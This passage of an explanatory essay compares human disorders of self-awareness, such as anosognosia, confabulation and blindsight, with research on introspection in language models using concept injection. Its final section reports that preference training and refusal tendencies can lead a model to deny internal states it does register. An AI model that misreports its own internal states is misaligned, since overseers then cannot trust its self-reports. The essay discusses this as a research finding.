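The weight *w* is how much the new evidence counts. In one version of the model, it is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the patient's neglect score. Suppose a patient predicts 8 and then rates the attempt 2. With no neglect, *w* is 1 and the new prediction is 2. If *n* is 1, *w* is a half and the new prediction is 5. This version fitted the patients' answers reasonably well on both sides. A version that took the weight from patients' own confidence ratings did not fit on the left, which suggests that their confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

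The study was small, and the key difference between left and right only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Kirsch and colleagues also disagree that two independent parts must break. They think anosognosia arises when processes that normally work together, including monitoring movement and seeing oneself as others do, become disconnected. On either account, noticing an error and learning from it are different abilities, so a test of one does not measure the other.

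### Not wanting to know

Joseph Babinski, who coined the word anosognosia in 1914, noticed that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years before it happened and then seemed not to care, so he wondered whether they were protecting themselves. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn later argued that they were. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before, and found that those with anosognosia had been more inclined to cope with trouble by denying it. This evidence is fairly weak because the people they asked already knew how the patients were behaving.

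There are better reasons to think emotion plays some part. One patient who recovered said she had kept hoping that she could move. Another, whom Gainotti mentions, became aware of his paralysis through video feedback, but this distressed him so much that he eventually tried to avoid the treatment. Beccherle and colleagues report that negative comments, such as "You are not doing well in this task", improved patients' awareness, while praise had no effect. This shows that emotion can change awareness, but it fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that denial is a defence, since one might expect people to defend themselves more when they feel worse.

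Motivation also doesn't explain some details well. It is not clear why someone protecting themselves would admit that a rubber hand was still when another person was supposed to move it. Doctors preparing some patients for epilepsy surgery inject a barbiturate that numbs one half of the brain, which can cause temporary anosognosia, yet people seem to have little reason to defend themselves against a paralysis that will soon pass. Three of four such patients became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move, and the fourth did after also seeing the arm fail to move. Oliver Turnbull and Mark Solms have proposed that the stroke damages a system in the right hemisphere that regulates emotion, so that patients cannot tolerate the bad news. This compromise is plausible, but it makes motivation part of the injury rather than an alternative explanation.

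### What the lesions have in common

If several processes have to fail, anosognosia should follow from damage to several systems, and the largest lesion studies support this. Pacella and colleagues examined scans of 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, 95 with anosognosia and 79 who were paralysed but aware of it. Besides mapping the damaged tissue, they estimated which long-distance connections each stroke had cut. They found that anosognosia was associated with damage to three systems:

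- the premotor loop, which helps to plan and monitor movements;
- the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory;
- the ventral attention network, which picks out events that matter.

No single system explained the condition. The best statistical model combined the cut connections with the directly damaged areas, and it did better than a model based only on age, lesion size, neglect, memory and similar factors. Everyone in the aware group scored 0 on Bisiach's scale, and everyone in the other group scored at least 2. That gap makes a difference between the groups easier to find, but we can learn little from the comparison about people with partial awareness.

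Monai and colleagues got a similar result with a rougher method. They traced the lesions of 28 patients with anosognosia from pictures in published papers and compared them with those of 35 stroke patients who had weakness or paralysis without anosognosia. No region was damaged more often in the patients with anosognosia, but their strokes had disconnected more of the areas around the insula, the prefrontal cortex and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Two of the disconnected pathways also appeared in Pacella and colleagues' results. Published pictures often show only a slice or two of the brain, so the tracings underestimated the size of the lesions. Monai and colleagues also could not adjust for neglect, which was much more common in the patients with anosognosia, so some of the extra disconnection may be related to neglect instead.

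In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) analysed 267 lesions that had caused weakness or loss of vision. Some of the patients were aware of their deficit and others were not. The researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy people to identify which regions normally communicate with each damaged spot. Unawareness of blindness was linked to visual areas, and unawareness of weakness to areas involved in movement and bodily feeling. Both were also linked to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are involved in memory.

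In Medical Xpress' *Study identifies brain network connections associated with anosognosia* (2023), Isaiah Kletenik proposes that people recognise a deficit by comparing what they see now with what they remember, then updating their beliefs about their abilities. Hirstein similarly argues that a system cannot detect a missing input without some record of what it used to receive. A person who cannot remember how well they used to see, or cannot form a new memory of having lost their sight, might go on assuming that nothing has changed.

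Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also found that some damage was specific to the lost ability and some was shared, but they located the shared damage in frontal and parietal regions that control attention. An abstract of the research, *Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (Monai, Palacino and colleagues), lists 16 cases of Anton syndrome from the literature, 16 patients blind in half of their visual field, and 28 cases of anosognosia for hemiplegia. The last group is apparently one that Monai and colleagues had already used, so the results are not fully independent. All these studies infer the disconnections from healthy brains rather than measuring them in the patients, and lesion mapping has critics. The general pattern of specific and shared damage is more secure than any particular list of regions.

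### Patients who cannot be interviewed

Doctors have associated anosognosia with the right hemisphere since Babinski, but part of this association may come from how they test for it. Damage to the left hemisphere often causes aphasia, a loss of language. Patients who cannot understand or answer questions cannot deny anything in an interview, so studies have tended to leave them out.

When researchers use pictures instead, the difference shrinks. With the VATA-M, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia. In another picture test, patients saw a one-handed and a two-handed task and chose which would be easier in their present condition. About 31% of 73 brain-damaged patients had a distorted view of their abilities, and the rate did not depend on which side of the brain was damaged.

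Gainotti still thinks the right hemisphere matters more, mainly because studies using barbiturate injections found an imbalance under more controlled conditions. But he argues in his 2023 review that this does not necessarily make it the seat of self-awareness. Patients with right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their neglect even more often than of their paralysis, although paralysis affects the bodily self more directly. He suggests instead that the right hemisphere, which has little language, works more automatically and unconsciously. The lesion studies cannot settle this, because Pacella and colleagues included only patients with right-hemisphere strokes and excluded those with severe language problems. The right hemisphere probably does have a larger role than the left, but the difference is probably smaller than interviews suggest.

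### What patients admit, and when

Patients who deny one deficit often admit another. Some know that their leg is paralysed but not that their arm is, while the reverse is rarer. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who denied that a paralysed limb belonged to them but did not deny that it was paralysed. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that the brain may have several comparators, each monitoring a different function. A patient who describes one deficit accurately may therefore be wrong about another.

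Patients may also show in their behaviour that they know more than they say. Some deny being paralysed but stay in bed, and others admit it but try to walk. Patients who deny their paralysis have responded more slowly to words related to it, as though the words meant something to them. In one case, a doctor gave a patient an injection of salt water and told him it would briefly paralyse his left arm, which was already paralysed. The patient then reported that the arm "seemed to want to do nothing". The same trick did not work on his good arm.

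The rubber-hand experiment suggests that the patient may have noticed his paralysis because, after the injection, he no longer expected his arm to move. It is also possible that he had known all along and the injection gave him an acceptable excuse. But not all patients have this implicit knowledge. Those Ramachandran tested kept choosing to tie a shoe, a task they could not do, even with money at stake.

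The wording of a question can also affect how patients answer. Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do various things in their present state, and then how well the examiner could do them "if I was in your present state". Some patients who overestimated themselves gave a realistic answer about the examiner, although both questions depend on the same knowledge. Besharati, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, confirmed this in 17 patients with anosognosia, who were more aware of their own paralysis when asked from a third-person perspective. Perspective made no significant difference for 17 other stroke patients. Anyone who asks a compressed language model about its own condition, as Izawa and colleagues did with quantized models, would have a similar reason to try more than one wording.

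Seeing oneself from outside can have a stronger effect. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a woman with severe anosognosia while they asked about her left arm. When they told her to reach for the examiner's hand with it, she used her right, and when they asked her to try with the left, she did nothing. After she watched the recording, her awareness returned suddenly and permanently. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two more patients who regained awareness after watching themselves on video, 15 and 89 days after their strokes. Their improvement did not automatically extend to every activity.

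The video may have worked where the patient's own failed attempts to move had not because, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out, someone watching a recording is no longer trying to move, so no intention overrides what they see. The recording also shows the patient from another person's viewpoint, which may avoid whatever is wrong with first-person monitoring. On either explanation, the woman's new belief was accurate, but she had learned of her paralysis much as an onlooker would.

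## What happens when damage hits the systems that check an answer?

People with memory confabulation are wrong about their past, present circumstances or plans, rather than about their own bodies, like people who deny their paralysis. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an artery burst at the front of her brain. She was convinced that she worked at the hospital, and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. The paper also describes a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court.

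Both women drew on real memories of their working lives, but they could not tell that those memories no longer applied. Other patients answer questions as accurately as before but are worse at telling which of their answers are right. In both conditions, the damage seems to affect patients' ability to check an answer more than their ability to produce one.

### Confabulating with and without a prompt

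Michael Kopelman distinguished provoked confabulations, which people produce when a question or a memory test puts pressure on them, from spontaneous ones, which come unprompted. Healthy people occasionally produce the provoked kind too. Schnider divides confabulations more finely, into four forms:

- intrusions in memory tests, such as recalling a word that was not on the list;
- momentary confabulations, which are false statements in conversation or in reply to questions;
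- fantastic confabulations, which defy any sense of plausibility;
- behaviourally spontaneous confabulations, which patients act on, as the psychiatrist did.

A theory that explains one form of confabulation may not explain the others. Schnider's theory covers only confabulations that patients act on, and only a fairly small share of patients with momentary confabulations have the fault it proposes.

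Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, object that many cases fit neither of Kopelman's categories. They also think the content is much the same in both. Patients usually mistake something they did often for a particular event, and bizarre stories made up less than 5% of the confabulations in their group's studies. One patient, MG, was waiting for his own brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. The radiologist suspected nothing, although there was no friend.

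### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider proposes that the brain checks whether each memory that comes to mind concerns the present, and suppresses those that do not. This "reality filter" would be in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, towards the back of the underside of the frontal lobes.

To test the filter, an examiner shows someone a long run of pictures and asks, for each one, whether it has already appeared in the current run. If a kettle appears and then returns twenty pictures later, the correct answers are "no" and then "yes", and the person can get both right by judging whether the kettle looks familiar. The examiner then repeats the test with the same pictures. When the kettle first appears in the second run, it already looks familiar, but the correct answer is still "no". The person has to set aside a genuine memory because it belongs to the earlier run.

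Healthy people find this easy, even when the second run starts a minute after the first. Amnesic patients who do not confabulate also do about as well on later runs as on the first. With each new run, patients who confuse past and present answer "yes" more often to pictures that have not yet appeared in that run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. Those who made more of these errors were more disoriented, and when patients improved on the test, they stopped confabulating. This is good evidence that the test measures something close to the cause of this kind of confabulation, and that poor memory alone does not produce it.

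The filter seems to work very quickly. When a familiar picture first appeared in the second run, healthy people's brain activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds differed from their response to every other picture. Signs of recognition came later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain judges whether a memory is current before the person knows what the memory is. If so, a patient with a broken filter would experience an outdated memory as current from the start, which may be why these patients are so sure of themselves.

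Schnider thinks the filter evolved from a much older ability called extinction, which means giving up an expectation once it stops coming true. Monkeys with damage to the same area have trouble with extinction, and many neurons there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider's group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the pattern as well as the others, but had more trouble switching once the target stopped appearing on the expected face. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept looking for the patients she expected, even though she never found them.

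The theory doesn't explain why only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal damage have lasting confusion, or why nearly all of them eventually recover. The test may also miss patients who are so amnesic that they remember nothing from the first run. One wary patient avoided the usual errors by rejecting every picture, but made them once the examiners told him that recognising real repeats would count too. The results are also less clear when researchers group patients by cause of injury instead of matching them for severity of amnesia.

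### Is the fault really about time?

Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues attribute confabulation to a broader fault in strategic retrieval, the process of searching memory and checking the results. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* explains that, in their view, two checks can fail. An early, automatic check makes a memory feel right, and a later, deliberate one verifies it. Both may have failed in Henry, who defended his claim that he had been married for four months by saying that his four children were adopted.

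In 1997 Moscovitch and Brenda Melo gave amnesic patients cue words and asked them to recall personal experiences or historical events. The patients who confabulated did so about both. A fault in sorting past experiences from present ones does not easily explain this, because historical events are general knowledge rather than the patient's own experiences. In 2006 Gilboa and colleagues found that confabulating patients failed Schnider's test and also had trouble telling apart items that closely resembled each other. Telling such items apart requires checking what a memory contains rather than when it is from.

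Schnider replies that these are different processes, because in healthy people spotting a lookalike produces an electrical signal of the opposite polarity to the reality filter's. He accepts that both may fail in some patients. He also reports that patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of executive function (abilities such as planning) than other patients with equally severe amnesia. This counts against the common view that confabulation is simply amnesia plus poor executive control.

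Dalla Barba and La Corte think the disorder affects "temporal consciousness", meaning a person's sense of their own past, present and future. Normally people can tell a unique event, such as last Tuesday's lunch, from a habit, such as having lunch. If a retired man loses this ability, he might report that he went to work yesterday, because he used to go every day. Their group found confabulations about the past, present and future in 20 patients with various brain injuries. One patient, MB, tried to leave the hospital to buy clothes, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs.

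Supporters of the temporal account also argue that the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, generates the confabulations. A review of 79 patients who confabulated found none with hippocampal damage, and another 28 also had normal hippocampi. In their view, damage around a working hippocampus distorts a person's sense of time, while complete loss of the hippocampus on both sides removes that sense and leaves the person with amnesia but no confabulation. Schnider says that some patients who confabulated did have extensive hippocampal damage. He finds the temporal account compatible with his own, but complains that its supporters have never proposed an experiment to test it.

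The evidence for the reality filter is strongest in patients who act on their false beliefs. The filter explains less about false answers in conversation. Poor checking of content is a more plausible explanation for those, and some patients may give them because they are embarrassed to have no answer.

### One network or many places?

Schnider overlaid the lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months and found the most overlap in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. He says every patient with a well-defined lesion had damage there or in a region directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain regions where lesions have led to confabulation. Both could be right if the scattered lesions disrupt a single network.

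*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* tested this idea with lesion network mapping, the method Kletenik and colleagues used for anosognosia. It uses scans of healthy people to infer what a lesion has disconnected. All 25 lesions that had caused spontaneous confabulation were connected to the mammillary bodies, small structures deep in the brain. These are often damaged in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common in alcoholics. The 25 lesions also had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex than did 53 lesions that had caused amnesia.

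Lesion network mapping is now in dispute. According to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in Nature Neuroscience that the method's maps would eventually converge on nearly the same network whatever the condition. VU Amsterdam, van den Heuvel's university, says that many published studies show almost identical networks. Cui, Zhu and colleagues defend the approach with a revised method in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*.

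If the critics are right, the connection shared by all 25 lesions means little. The comparison with amnesia is harder to dismiss, because a pattern common to every condition should largely cancel out when researchers compare two conditions. The case for the orbitofrontal cortex also doesn't depend on network mapping, since many patients have direct damage there.

### Showing patients their mistakes

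The treatment trial tested whether patients who confabulate can learn to check their answers. Its 20 patients had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten had nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or facts about their own life, then tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist pointed out every error and showed the original item again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. The therapist also advised patients that giving no answer was better than guessing.

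The researchers measured recall before and after the three weeks, using different items and giving no feedback.

| Average number of responses | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so they had not simply learned to keep quiet. Hirstein's index, calculated from these averages, fell from 0.53 to 0.27 in the treated group and rose from 0.50 to 0.65 in the waiting group. Five patients from the waiting group later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Before treatment, all ten treated patients had been acting on their confabulations in daily life. Afterwards only one still did, sporadically.

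On standard memory tests, the patients still had trouble learning and recalling things, but they made fewer false additions. The researchers argue that patients would be unlikely to improve so quickly if the injury had destroyed the checking processes. They suggest that the later, deliberate checks had survived, but that patients did not use them because nothing made them doubt their first answer. This is plausible, and the early filter could still have been broken, since patients might learn to compensate with deliberate checking.

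The trial has clear weaknesses. A neuropsychologist assigned patients to groups in sequence rather than at random, and the therapist knew which group each patient was in. The waiting patients did not get similar attention from a therapist, so the trial cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of nine sessions of practice. The researchers also analysed results from the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest. The effect is large enough that it is probably real, but a bigger randomised trial could well show a smaller effect.

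Corrections from relatives often do not help. Relatives can rarely prove that a memory is false, and patients may explain the correction away with another confabulation.

### Measuring whether confidence is informative

Patients who confabulate have usually lost some of their memory as well as the ability to check it. To find out whether someone can still do a task but has lost insight into how well they do it, researchers have to measure confidence separately from accuracy.

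*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity from calibration. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Someone who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one has perfect sensitivity but poor calibration, because they are nearly certain of answers that are wrong.

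A common measure of sensitivity is the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). "Type 2" means it scores people's judgements of their answers rather than the answers themselves. It is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

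Suppose three people each answer 100 questions with "left" or "right" and say whether they are confident or unsure about each answer. Each person says they are confident 55 times.

| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Type-2 AUROC | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 44 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Carla | 36 of 60 | 19 of 40 | 0.56 | 1.07 |

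Anna and Ben are equally accurate and equally confident overall, but only Anna's confidence helps us tell right answers from wrong ones. She is confident about 62.5% of her right answers and 25% of her wrong ones. If we pick one of each at random, the chance that she was confident only about the right one is 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The chance of a tie is about 0.44, and ties count as half, so her AUROC is about 0.47 + 0.22 = 0.69. Ben is confident about 55% of his answers, whether they are right or wrong.

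Carla's AUROC is much lower than Anna's, but she doesn't necessarily have less insight. She finds the questions harder, so she has less evidence to base her confidence on. The ratio meta-d′/d′ corrects for this.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") describes how well someone can tell the two options apart. If Anna has no preference for either side, she answers "left" on 80% of the questions where that is correct and on 20% of those where it is not. Then:

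d′ = *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.2) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. Anna's is about 1.60, which gives a ratio of 1.60/1.68, or 0.95. She therefore uses nearly all the available evidence when she judges her answers. Ben's meta-d′ is 0. Carla's ratio is close to 1, so she judges her answers about as well as anyone could with so little evidence.

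If compression made a language model worse at a task, its type-2 AUROC could fall in the same way even if the model could still judge its answers as well as before. Servajean and Servajean compared three models on a task that asked whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508, but the differences between the three models' ratios were too small to be clearly important.

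The ratio also has limits. It applies to tasks with two options and relies on assumptions about how evidence varies, and recent work has challenged the idea that it is fully independent of skill and general overconfidence.

### Prefrontal injuries that spare the task

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) used this ratio in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* to look for a loss of insight without a loss of skill. They tested 7 patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex (at the very front of the brain), 11 with damage to the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. Surgeons had removed brain tissue from the patients at least six months earlier to treat tumours or epilepsy.

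In the perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a wrong one, which kept everyone's accuracy at about 65%. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. Each task had 200 trials.

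| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: accuracy | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: meta-d′/d′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: meta-d′/d′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

When the patients with anterior prefrontal damage judged dots, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the others' did. This would not have shown up in their accuracy, which matched the others', or in their average confidence, which was about the same.

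Their confidence about words was as informative as other participants', so they had not lost insight in general. Fleming and colleagues conclude that the brain judges perception and memory with at least partly separate systems. They acknowledge that judging dots might be harder, so that partial damage to one shared system would show up there first. Ruling that out would require patients with the opposite pattern. The prefrontal group was also small, its lesions extended into neighbouring areas, and the evidence that it differed from the temporal lobe group was borderline.

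Other studies suggest that judgements about memory rely on other parts of the frontal lobes. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found that monkeys need the superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper, outer part of the frontal lobes, to judge their own memories, but not the orbitofrontal cortex.

*The neural basis of metacognitive ability* reviews work on the "feeling of knowing", a person's prediction that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome made less accurate predictions than other amnesic patients, although both groups recognised the same number of answers. In another study, patients with damage to the lower inner part of the right frontal lobe made worse predictions, but their confidence in the answers they gave was still informative. One kind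 of self-report about a memory can therefore fail while another still works.

### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex for a few minutes

Researchers can briefly disturb a patch of a healthy person's brain with magnetic pulses and compare the person with and without the pulses. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) cites such experiments as causal evidence that the outer prefrontal cortex supports insight into one's performance on a task but not the performance itself, though the results conflict more than this suggests.

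In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported that stimulating this area on both sides lowered meta-d′ in a visual task while accuracy held steady. In 2017 Daniel Bor and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect after excluding participants whose data they considered unreliable. Eugene Ruby and colleagues replied that these exclusions had left the study with too little power to detect an effect. In 2016 Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues found that stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex made people's confidence more informative, the opposite of what the results from Fleming and colleagues' patients would suggest.

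The stimulation studies so far add little support to the lesion findings. The two sets of results need not match, though, because losing tissue permanently is different from having it disturbed for a few minutes.

### Do people with blindsight really see nothing?

TN, who avoided every obstacle in a corridor although he was blind, is an extreme case of blindsight. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a more typical case, DB, a man whose surgeon had removed part of his right visual cortex. DB said he could not see things on his left. When the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could reach towards lights there and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

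Blindsight seems to be a skill that patients don't know they have, and some experiments on confidence support this. In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked another patient, GY, to bet on his answers about stimuli in his blind field. He answered correctly about 70% of the time, so he would have earned the most by always betting high, but he bet high on only about half of his correct answers. Critics pointed out that people who dislike losing money may bet low even when they have some idea that they are right.

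John Campion and colleagues argued in 1983 that some blindsight patients might be detecting stray light that reached the healthy part of their visual field, or using surviving patches of visual cortex. They also suggested that blindsight could be ordinary but extremely weak vision. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues that patients have degraded conscious vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. Morten Overgaard and colleagues had found some support for this in 2008. They let a patient rate clarity on four levels instead of answering "seen" or "not seen", and her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported.

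Caution does not seem to explain everything. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey compared GY's d′, a measure of sensitivity meant to be independent of how willing someone is to say "yes", on two tasks. GY was less sensitive when he had to say whether a stimulus was there than when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. Healthy people looking at very faint stimuli showed no such difference.

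Blindsight is a weaker example of spared skill than it first appears. Patients with blindsight do far worse in their blind field than healthy people do, and some may have a faint experience that a yes-or-no question misses. Still, cautious reporting of normal vision probably doesn't fully explain blindsight, at least in the patient GY.

### A man who kept most of his self-awareness

In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) tested whether destroying a few frontal regions abolishes self-awareness. They studied R, a 57-year-old man who had had a severe brain infection in 1980. The infection had destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and most of his medial prefrontal cortex. Various theories had treated each of these regions as essential to self-awareness.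 The infection had also destroyed his hippocampus on both sides, leaving him with severe amnesia.

R's intelligence was normal, and so were most of his results on tests of self-awareness. When an experimenter secretly put eye shadow on his nose, R wiped it off as soon as he saw himself in a mirror. Like healthy people, he found his own touch less ticklish than someone else's. When he moved a box on a screen and the computer sometimes took control away, he judged his level of control as accurately as healthy participants did.

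His knowledge of his own character was less accurate. He described his personality consistently from one year to the next, but his description didn't match his family's. He rated himself as introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as outgoing. His family said he had been more reserved before the infection. Philippi and colleagues suggest that his amnesia had kept him from updating his picture of himself.

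R had also lost his sense of smell, but he flatly denied it. Blindfolded, he could not identify a lemon by smell. When the experimenter removed the blindfold, R said he could smell the lemon and explained, "I guess sight makes things easier." Philippi and colleagues suggest that seeing the lemon brought back memories of how lemons smell.

The case is strong evidence that these regions are not necessary for self-awareness in general, although R's brain had had about 30 years to adapt. It does not contradict Fleming and colleagues' results, because R did not have to rate his confidence in each of a series of answers. His self-reports varied greatly in accuracy from one ability to another. He described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory", which was roughly true but too mild, yet he said he would not believe anyone who told him that he could not smell.

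## Do language models have parts that serve self-report and could fail on their own?

Fleming and colleagues' patients lost insight into one kind of answer but could still give such answers. Damage to a language model could be that selective only if some components mattered for self-reports and little else.

So far, researchers have found candidate parts for only a few narrow kinds of self-report. Most of these reports are about either a disturbance in the model's own activations or the model's confidence in an answer.

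### Injecting a concept

Simply asking a model about its internal states reveals little, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of their thoughts, which it can imitate. Concept injection gives researchers a known internal state to ask about. To prepare a "bread" injection, they run the prompt "Tell me about bread", save the activation just before the reply, and subtract the average activation for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. They multiply it by a number that sets its strength, then add it to the model's activations during a conversation that never mentions bread.

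Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, used this method on Claude models. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it meets four criteria. Two are that the description is faithful and grounded. The others are:

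- internality: the state influences the description inside the network, not through text that the model has already written and can read back;
- metacognitive representation: the network registers that it is in the state before it produces the description.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers inject "love" into a model and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as most replies would, and continue with "love" only because the injection made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there was an injected thought, since making "love" more likely does not directly lead the model to answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect.

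Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as any model tested. It detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through its layers. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model did not say "yes" any more often, so the injections were not simply making it more likely to say "yes" to any question.

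In one failed trial, after an "ocean" injection, the model replied that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its wording, but the model did not report detecting it. Very strong injections produced garbled text or replies that ignored the question, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". Even on successful trials, researchers can verify only the detection and the name of the concept. When the model adds that a thought felt "overly intense", it may be confabulating.

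Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended choices they had not made. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The effect was strongest when the injection was at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two kinds of report depend on different mechanisms.

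### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components responsible for detection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. The researchers used a trained approximation of the MLPs to split their activity into features, each responding to something fairly specific, such as words about geology.

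They found two kinds of feature that matter for detection. "Gates" push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carriers" are in earlier layers, just after the injection, and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some carriers respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to things like exclamations. When the carriers together suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "yes".

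Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. On trials with an injection, they reset the leading gates to their normal activity, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, and the model then reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Damage that kept the gates active would therefore make the model deny real disturbances, while damage that left them inactive might make it report disturbances that never happened.

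The carriers are harder to damage selectively. Removing all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled the gate's activity. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing only the top-ranked ones reduced detection modestly.

Naming a concept relies on largely different components from detecting it. Macar and colleagues also made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected a thought, so that it had to name one. Resetting the gates reduced how often it named the concept correctly only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best when they injected concepts in the middle layers, while naming worked best when they injected them in the late layers.

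In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar split in large open models, which could often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Split-brain patients, likewise, can sometimes tell that something has appeared on their left but not what it is. The models' wrong guesses are partly grounded and partly confabulated, because their activations really were disturbed, but not by the concept they named.

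### Training a model to notice, and to deny

The ability to detect injections seems to develop late in training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether there had been an injection.

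Macar and colleagues could see when this changed in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developers have published copies from successive stages of its training. Training on examples of good responses did not help. False alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers ran their own version of this training, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they shuffled which response in each pair counted as better, the gap was 0.6 points. They conclude that the detection circuit is absent from base models, although the main gate's usual pattern of activity was still present in Gemma's base version in a weaker form.

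Post-training can also teach a model to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's general tendency to refuse requests, its detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report an injection can therefore reflect trained denial. Similarly, Vogel writes in *Small models can introspect, too* (2025) that post-training had convinced a small Qwen model that it could not introspect.

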